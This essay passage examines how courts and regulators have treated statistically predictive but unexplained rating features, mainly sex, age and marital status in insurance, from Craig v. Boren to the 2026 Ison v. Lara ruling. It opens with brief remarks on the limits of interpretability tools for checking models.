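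The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team had turned by December 2025 from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic now monitors models in use with the help of tools that translate the models' internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

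Checking these models remains difficult even with recent improvements. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on refining a tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They improved it mostly by discarding parts of the data that produced poor readings, and they also had to filter out spurious words. An employer that rents a commercial model usually could not use such a tool, because it receives the model's answers but not its activations.

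## Whether a correlation is enough in court

A company may have to defend a feature in court even if it cannot explain why the feature predicts risk. Most of the leading cases predate learned models and concern simple features such as sex or marital status, but they involve the same dispute over whether a correlation needs a reason behind it. Courts have seldom required proof that a feature causes the outcome. They have rejected features mainly because a statute or constitution protected the attribute itself, and in those cases accurate statistics have been a weak defense.

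### Beer, pensions and car insurance

In the 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18% of women. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck the law down under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which lets a government classify people by sex only if the classification is substantially related to an important aim. The court considered 2% too weak a link to justify restricting all young men because of the few who drove drunk.

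An actuary would notice instead that the men's arrest rate was 11 times the women's, a much larger ratio than the roughly twofold difference in claims between drivers with the lowest and highest credit scores. Both readings are correct. Arrests were so rare that, with equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between being male and being arrested would be only about 0.09. Most insurance features look weak by this standard, since most drivers in any group make no claim in a given year. *Craig* doesn't rule them out, because it restricts governments rather than private insurers and applies to attributes such as sex.

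The court also doubted the figures, suggesting that police might arrest drunk young men but see drunk young women safely home. In a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, 14.6% of young men and 11.5% of young women had alcohol in their blood, a ratio of 1.3 rather than 11. The survey counted even traces of alcohol, so it does not prove that the police were lenient, but it shows that the gap between the sexes depended on what the state measured. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, called proving broad sociological propositions by statistics "a dubious business". He added that, by the state's logic, studies of drinking could justify laws favouring Jews and Italian Catholics. The decision did not depend on why young men drove drunk more often.

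Two years later, in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the court ruled against the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power for making female employees pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary. The department charged women more because they live longer on average and so collect more. The court accepted that this generalisation was true. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex, and many women do not outlive the average man.

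The department argued that without the higher contributions, men would subsidise women. The court replied that all insurance involves subsidies from better risks to worse ones, and that "nothing more than habit" makes a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair than one from fit people to unfit people. It mentioned that men's heavier smoking might explain much of the difference in lifespan, but its reasoning would apply equally if biology explained all of it. The ruling applied only to employers, who could still give men and women equal sums at retirement and let them buy pensions on the open market, where insurers could charge women more.

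Car insurers faced weaker rules, and in Florida a regulator tried to strengthen them by requiring causation. Dade County petitioned the state's insurance department in January 1978 to ban rating by age, sex, marital status and school grades. Insurance commissioner Bill Gunter held hearings and banned all of these except age. In his accompanying report, Gunter attributed the difference in accidents between men and women to mileage, vehicle ownership and use. He found no direct causal relationship between marriage and accidents, and complained that no insurer had produced data linking grades to safe driving. Good grades might even give a student more access to the family car.

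Gunter conceded that age was a convenient mixture of maturity, experience and driving habits, but kept it because it correlated strongly with losses and nobody had offered a workable replacement. So even this regulator did not apply a causal test to every feature.

The insurers challenged the ban in *State, Dept. of Ins. v. Ins. Services Office* (1983), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal. The department argued that a rating factor is unfair unless it has a causal connection to expected losses. The court rejected that argument by two votes to one. State law prohibited insurers only from "unfairly" discriminating solely on the basis of the four features, and the legislature had considered and rejected stricter wording. The majority took fairness to mean actuarial accuracy, as the department had for years. The opinion gives no accident rates, but the department admitted that among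 drivers aged 25 and under, women had lower losses than men, and married people had lower losses than unmarried people.

The dissenting judge, Robert Smith, listed twelve ways to read the same sentence of the statute and argued that the choice among them belonged to the department. The majority said it was not judging whether the ban was wise. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a regulator needs clear legal authority to demand causation, but little evidence about whether regulators should demand it.

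Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner succeeded a year later under a similar statute, which also prohibited "unfairly discriminatory" rates. The Hartford Accident and Indemnity Company argued that this meant only actuarially unsound rates, but in 1984 the state's supreme court upheld the commissioner's rejection of Hartford's sex-based car insurance rates. The court allowed the commissioner to interpret the statute in light of the Equal Rights Amendment in Pennsylvania's constitution, which forbids denying or limiting equal rights because of sex. Hartford's statistics could not justify the rates under that interpretation, and an explanation of why men crash more would not have changed the result.

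### When the explanation makes things worse

In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks courts should ask why sex predicts an outcome. A company or agency that calls for a causal explanation usually hopes it will justify using a feature, but Hellman wants courts to ask because the explanation may be the reason to reject the feature.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing. The defendant objected that the tool considered his sex. The court answered that considering sex made the scores more accurate and therefore did not violate his right to due process (fair procedures). It did not decide whether using sex violates equal protection, because he had not raised the point.

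Hellman would have courts presume that using sex to predict a trait is unlawful if past injustice plausibly explains the correlation between them and using sex would compound that injustice. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the American military automatically paid allowances for servicemen's wives, but servicewomen had to prove that their husbands depended on them. Sex predicted dependency well, partly because employers and social norms had kept women out of paid work. Hellman credits Catharine MacKinnon with the observation that such predictions would be even more accurate in a more sexist society, but that this would hardly make the rule more acceptable.

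The result is different when male and female recruits have separate fitness standards. Injustice less plausibly explains why men can do more chin-ups, and separate standards open jobs to women rather than closing them.

Hellman also imagines a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has beaten her. Victims of domestic violence are more likely to die in the coming year, for an obvious reason, so the surcharge would satisfy any demand for a causal account of the feature. But it makes the victim pay for what somebody else did to her. Hellman treats this as a strong reason against the surcharge, though not always a decisive one, since other customers must bear the cost if the victim does not. The legal proposal covers only governments, and Hellman takes no position in the article on what private companies owe.

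The effect of using sex as a feature also depends on how the model uses it. An ordinary input for sex would usually lower women's scores for reoffending, because women commit fewer crimes. But according to Hellman, COMPAS compared defendants with others of their own sex. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend. A woman with a 25% risk is above the average for women, and a man with a 35% risk is below the average for men, so a score that ranks each within their own sex could rate her as more dangerous than him. Explaining why men commit more crime would not reveal this problem.

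The theory only partly describes what American courts do, and is better read as advice to them. Hellman concedes that the *Frontiero* court did not rely on it. *Craig* also fits poorly, since someone would have to argue that past injustice made young men drive drunk. The hardest case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which a state preferred veterans for civil service jobs, although the military had largely excluded women. The preference compounded that exclusion, but the Supreme Court upheld it because it did not mention sex and the state had not adopted it to harm women. Hellman concludes that this part of the law should change.

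### A Canadian judge who required a cause

Canada's highest court has debated the question more directly. In 1983 Michael Bates complained that Zurich Insurance charged him more than it would charge a young single woman with the same driving record, or a driver over 25. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibited discrimination by age, sex and marital status, but section 21 let car insurers distinguish people on those grounds if they had "reasonable and bona fide" reasons. The courts had to decide how much evidence an insurer needed to qualify for this exception.

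A board of inquiry sided with Bates because Zurich had not shown that giving up the classification would undermine the essence of its business. Two Ontario courts disagreed with the board. On 25 June 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Zurich in *Ontario Human Rights Commission v. Zurich Insurance Company*, with two judges dissenting.

Justice John Sopinka wrote the majority opinion. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Discriminatory auto insurance rates allowed for bona fide reasons* summarises his two-part test: the rate must follow sound and accepted insurance practice, and the insurer must have no practical alternative. Zurich met the first part because young male drivers had proportionately more accidents, and more serious ones. Sopinka did not think this was enough, because allowing discrimination based on statistical averages alone would perpetuate stereotypes, and business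 convenience could not override human rights.

Zurich won on the second part. Ontario's superintendent of insurance required insurers to report data by certain categories, and in 1983 no statistics were available for classifying drivers by non-discriminatory features. Sopinka expected insurers to look for better features, but would not make them abandon the old system before they had found any.

Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé applied a stricter test, adapted from an earlier case about a town that refused to hire its employees' relatives. The insurer must honestly believe that the distinction reflects the cost of the risk, and must use a reasonable means of grouping similar risks. The distinction must also have a rational connection to the risk, which she took to mean a causal one. She accepted that Zurich had acted in good faith. But insurers had never separated the effects of age, sex and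 marital status from other influences on accidents, and she thought they had relied instead on "myth and stereotype". In her view, accepting a correlation alone would mean accepting the stereotyping that human rights law prohibits.

Suppose young men drive an average of 15,000 kilometres a year and have 9 accidents for every 100 drivers, while young women drive 10,000 kilometres and have 6. Both groups then have 6 accidents per million kilometres. An insurer that rates by sex will charge men 50% more, so a man who drives 10,000 kilometres will pay too much and a woman who drives 15,000 will pay too little. The majority would accept these rates as long as the insurer had no usable data on distance. L'Heureux-Dubé would reject them, because nobody had shown that being male, rather than driving further, raised the risk.

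An insurer could reply that sex has a causal effect in this example, if it is the reason young men drive further. The causal test is therefore ambiguous about whether an effect through another feature counts. It is more sensible not to count such an effect when the insurer could measure the other feature, since charging for distance would be more accurate and less discriminatory.

Marriage may make people drive more carefully, or careful people may be more likely to marry. To find out, insurers could compare drivers' claims before and after they married, using unmarried drivers of the same age to account for the effects of growing older. The answer could decide the case under L'Heureux-Dubé's test, but for the majority it would matter only if it pointed to a usable substitute for marital status.

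In practice the two tests will often give the same result, because anyone who finds the cause has usually found a better feature to base premiums on. But when nobody knows the cause, the majority's test favours the insurer and L'Heureux-Dubé's favours the customer.

Justice Beverley McLachlin, the other dissenter, accepted the majority's test but thought Zurich had failed it. The insurer had to prove that it had no practical alternative, and it could not do so because it had not collected the data. She warned that a lack of evidence of alternatives does not mean there are none. This is the better argument, since otherwise an insurer benefits from not looking for alternatives. L'Heureux-Dubé added that Zurich already rated drivers over 25 by their accident records and distance driven, and that there was no evidence these features would fail for younger drivers. New drivers have little accident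 record to judge, but an insurer can still measure how far they drive.

Florida's commissioner, Gunter, had handled the same problem more carefully in 1979. He kept age as a factor because he had no substitute, but his decision also committed the state to making insurers collect data that might reveal one. A similar order in *Zurich* would have let the insurer keep its rates for a time without rewarding it for lacking that data.

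Later Canadian rulings show that insurers need evidence but not necessarily a causal study. In 1995 an Ontario court upheld the refusal of disability benefits to a man with HIV, under a clause that excluded employees who had received medical care shortly before their cover began. It found that his HIV status would have substantially increased the risk. In *Gibbs* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected an employer's insurance plan that paid people with physical disabilities until age 65 but stopped paying most people with mental disabilities after two years. The court contrasted the plan with Zurich's rates, which the company had supported with evidence, and said the two-year limit appeared to rest on a stereotype.

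### Sex as a substitute for other differences

European Union law once had an exception much like Ontario's. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let member states permit differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the Belgian law that used the exception. On 1 March 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective 21 December 2012.

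The court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal treatment and treated men and women as comparable for insurance, so an exception without a time limit defeated that aim. It did not find fault with the insurers' statistics. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had argued that diet, smoking, work and driving habits affect how long people live or how often they crash, and that insurers use sex as a substitute for these factors because it is easy to record. She suggested that clear biological differences might justify different treatment. The court reached the same result without adopting her argument.

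After the judgment, insurers needed to know which features correlated with sex they could still use. In guidelines issued in December 2011, the European Commission allowed features that are true risk factors in their own right. A car insurer could base prices on engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not on the driver's height or weight. This is a kind of causal requirement for proxies, although it comes from the guidelines and not from the judgment. As in the earlier mileage example, the price put on a true risk factor can still include a charge for being male.

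### Proving that a practice causes a disparity

Courts require proof of causation in many discrimination cases, but they usually mean proof that a company's practice caused the gap between groups, not that a feature causes the outcome it predicts.

The leading American example is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit alleged that the way Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing kept such housing in minority neighbourhoods. Between 1999 and 2008, the state had approved credits for 49.7% of the units proposed in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. The case went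 back to a trial judge, who dismissed it in 2016 because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

A plaintiff suing a mortgage lender might meet this requirement by running the lender's model with and without credit scores. If removing the scores cut the gap in approvals from 20 percentage points to 8, that would be good evidence that using them caused 12 points of the gap. The experiment would not show whether a low score makes anyone default. A plaintiff who cannot run the model will struggle to show even that the scores affected the gap.

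British claimants have an easier task. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The chance of differences this large arising by luck was about 0.1%. Nobody knew why the test had this effect, but the Court of Appeal thought the claimants had to explain it.

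Lady Hale held in the UK Supreme Court that claimants must show that a practice puts their group at a particular disadvantage and that it disadvantaged them personally, but they need not show why the practice has that effect. The employer can then try to justify the practice. Applicants challenging a learned model can therefore rely on an unexplained correlation as evidence of disadvantage. An employer that defends the model with a correlation it cannot explain can't object merely because the applicants' evidence is also unexplained.

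### How the exceptions decided the cases

Leaving aside the disputes about disparities, the main cases fit the idea that features fall when the law protects the attribute, but it needs one refinement:

| Case | Feature | What the law said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Craig*, 1976 | Sex | Constitution requires a substantial relationship to an important aim | Rejected |
| *Manhart*, 1978 | Sex | Employment statute has no exception for accurate averages | Rejected |
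| Florida, 1983 | Sex, marital status, school grades | Insurance statute prohibits only "unfair" discrimination | Allowed |
| *Hartford*, 1984 | Sex | State constitution guarantees equal rights | Rejected |
| *Zurich*, 1992 | Age, sex, marital status | Human rights statute has an exception for reasonable grounds | Allowed |
| *Test-Achats*, 2011 | Sex | Directive requires equal treatment, and the court removed its exception | Rejected |

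No majority in these cases required proof that the feature caused the losses. Florida and Ontario both had laws that named the attributes, but insurers could still use those attributes because each law contained a qualification that insurers could satisfy with statistics.

These cases also reached court because somebody had grounds to sue. A driver who pays more because of an unprotected feature, such as a choice of browser, often has no discrimination claim, so court rulings cannot show how judges would treat most features in a learned model. *Loomis* shows that a court may allow even a protected attribute if the defendant relies on the wrong part of the constitution.

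### Marital status in California

California seemed to have closed the legal gap that insurers had used in Florida. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires car insurers to set rates mainly by driving record, annual mileage and years of experience. They may use other factors only if the insurance commissioner adopts them by regulation and they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Insurers submit historical loss data to support the differences in their rates, but they do not have to explain why the groups differ. The proposition also subjects insurers to the state's civil rights laws.

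In 1994 Commissioner John Garamendi prohibited insurers from using marital status, age and sex, because drivers cannot control such characteristics. Two years later his successor, Chuck Quackenbush, adopted the permanent regulations and let insurers use marital status, because he concluded that this was not unfair discrimination under the Unruh Civil Rights Act. That act prohibits discrimination by businesses, but it did not mention marital status until the legislature added it in 2005. In 2008 the legislature also amended an insurance statute so that no characteristic listed in the act could by itself justify a higher car insurance rate.

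Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers sued in 2022 to make the commissioner withdraw the regulation. They alleged that unmarried people paid about $56 to $100 more than married people. The California Court of Appeal ruled against them by two votes to one in *Ison v. Lara* on 16 July 2026.

The drivers did not challenge the correlation. The majority took this to mean that they accepted a substantial relationship between marital status and losses. Presiding Justice Alison Tucher, who dissented, read their briefs as taking no position on whether insurers had the actuarial support they needed. The court did not examine any accident figures or ask why married drivers might be safer. The audit of Italian quotes described earlier found that married drivers fared slightly worse than others, which is some reason to doubt that marriage has the same effect everywhere.

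The majority relied on a clause in the Unruh Act, under which the act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law". It held that the 1996 regulation counts as law and takes precedence over the act because it is more specific. The commissioner had also argued that insurers have a legitimate business interest in pricing by risk, but the majority found it unnecessary to decide that point. California Courts Newsroom's *Being unmarried can mean higher car insurance payments in California, court rules* (2026) gave a misleading impression by attributing the ruling to evidence that unmarried drivers have more accidents and file more claims.

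The 2008 amendment was a harder obstacle, because its wording appears to prohibit what the insurers were doing. The majority relied on a letter in which the bill's author, John Laird, said that he did not intend to amend Proposition 103's provisions on rating factors and that changing the optional factors would require action by the commissioner. Tucher thought the letter was consistent with the plain meaning of the statute. She read it to mean that Laird saw no need to amend Proposition 103 because it already required insurers to obey the civil rights laws, including later additions to them.

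Her broader objection was that a regulation cannot override the laws that authorise it. She wrote that the majority's reasoning made the result depend on a "quirk of chronology". If Garamendi's prohibition had still been in force in 2005, insurers would have had no regulation to rely on, and the new civil rights protection would have applied to them. This is a strong criticism, because the evidence about married and unmarried drivers would have been the same in either case.

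Tucher also explained that accuracy should not settle the matter. Every optional factor must be substantially related to losses, but that relationship is "not an excuse for conduct that violates the Act". She cited a 1985 ruling that a nightclub could not give women discounts even though its ladies' night was its most profitable. By contrast, in 2000 a California court accepted different rates for different postcodes, partly because territory was substantially related to losses. Tucher distinguished that case because the Act does not protect people by where they live.

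On her view, an insurer with good data may charge for a postcode but not for being single. Neither she nor the majority asked for a causal account of either factor, so they disagreed only about how much protection the law gives to marital status. *Ison* fits the pattern of the older cases only because the majority found an exception in an act that seemed to protect marital status outright.

Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) reported on 17 September, two months after the ruling, that Commissioner Ricardo Lara was proposing a regulation to prohibit the practice his department had defended in court. Lara said that prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married", and that rates should not reflect personal circumstances unrelated to driving.

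That statement is hard to reconcile with a regulation that rests on a substantial relationship between marital status and losses, unless Lara meant that the relationship is not causal. The proposal does not depend on resolving that question. Florida's commissioner lost in 1983 because the legislature had not given the department power to ban the features, but California's commissioner has express power over optional rating factors, which his department used in 2018 to remove gender. Insurers could oppose the new rule by showing that marital status predicts claims, but *Ison* would do little to support that argument. The decision upheld the regulation that allows the factor without holding that the commissioner must keep it.
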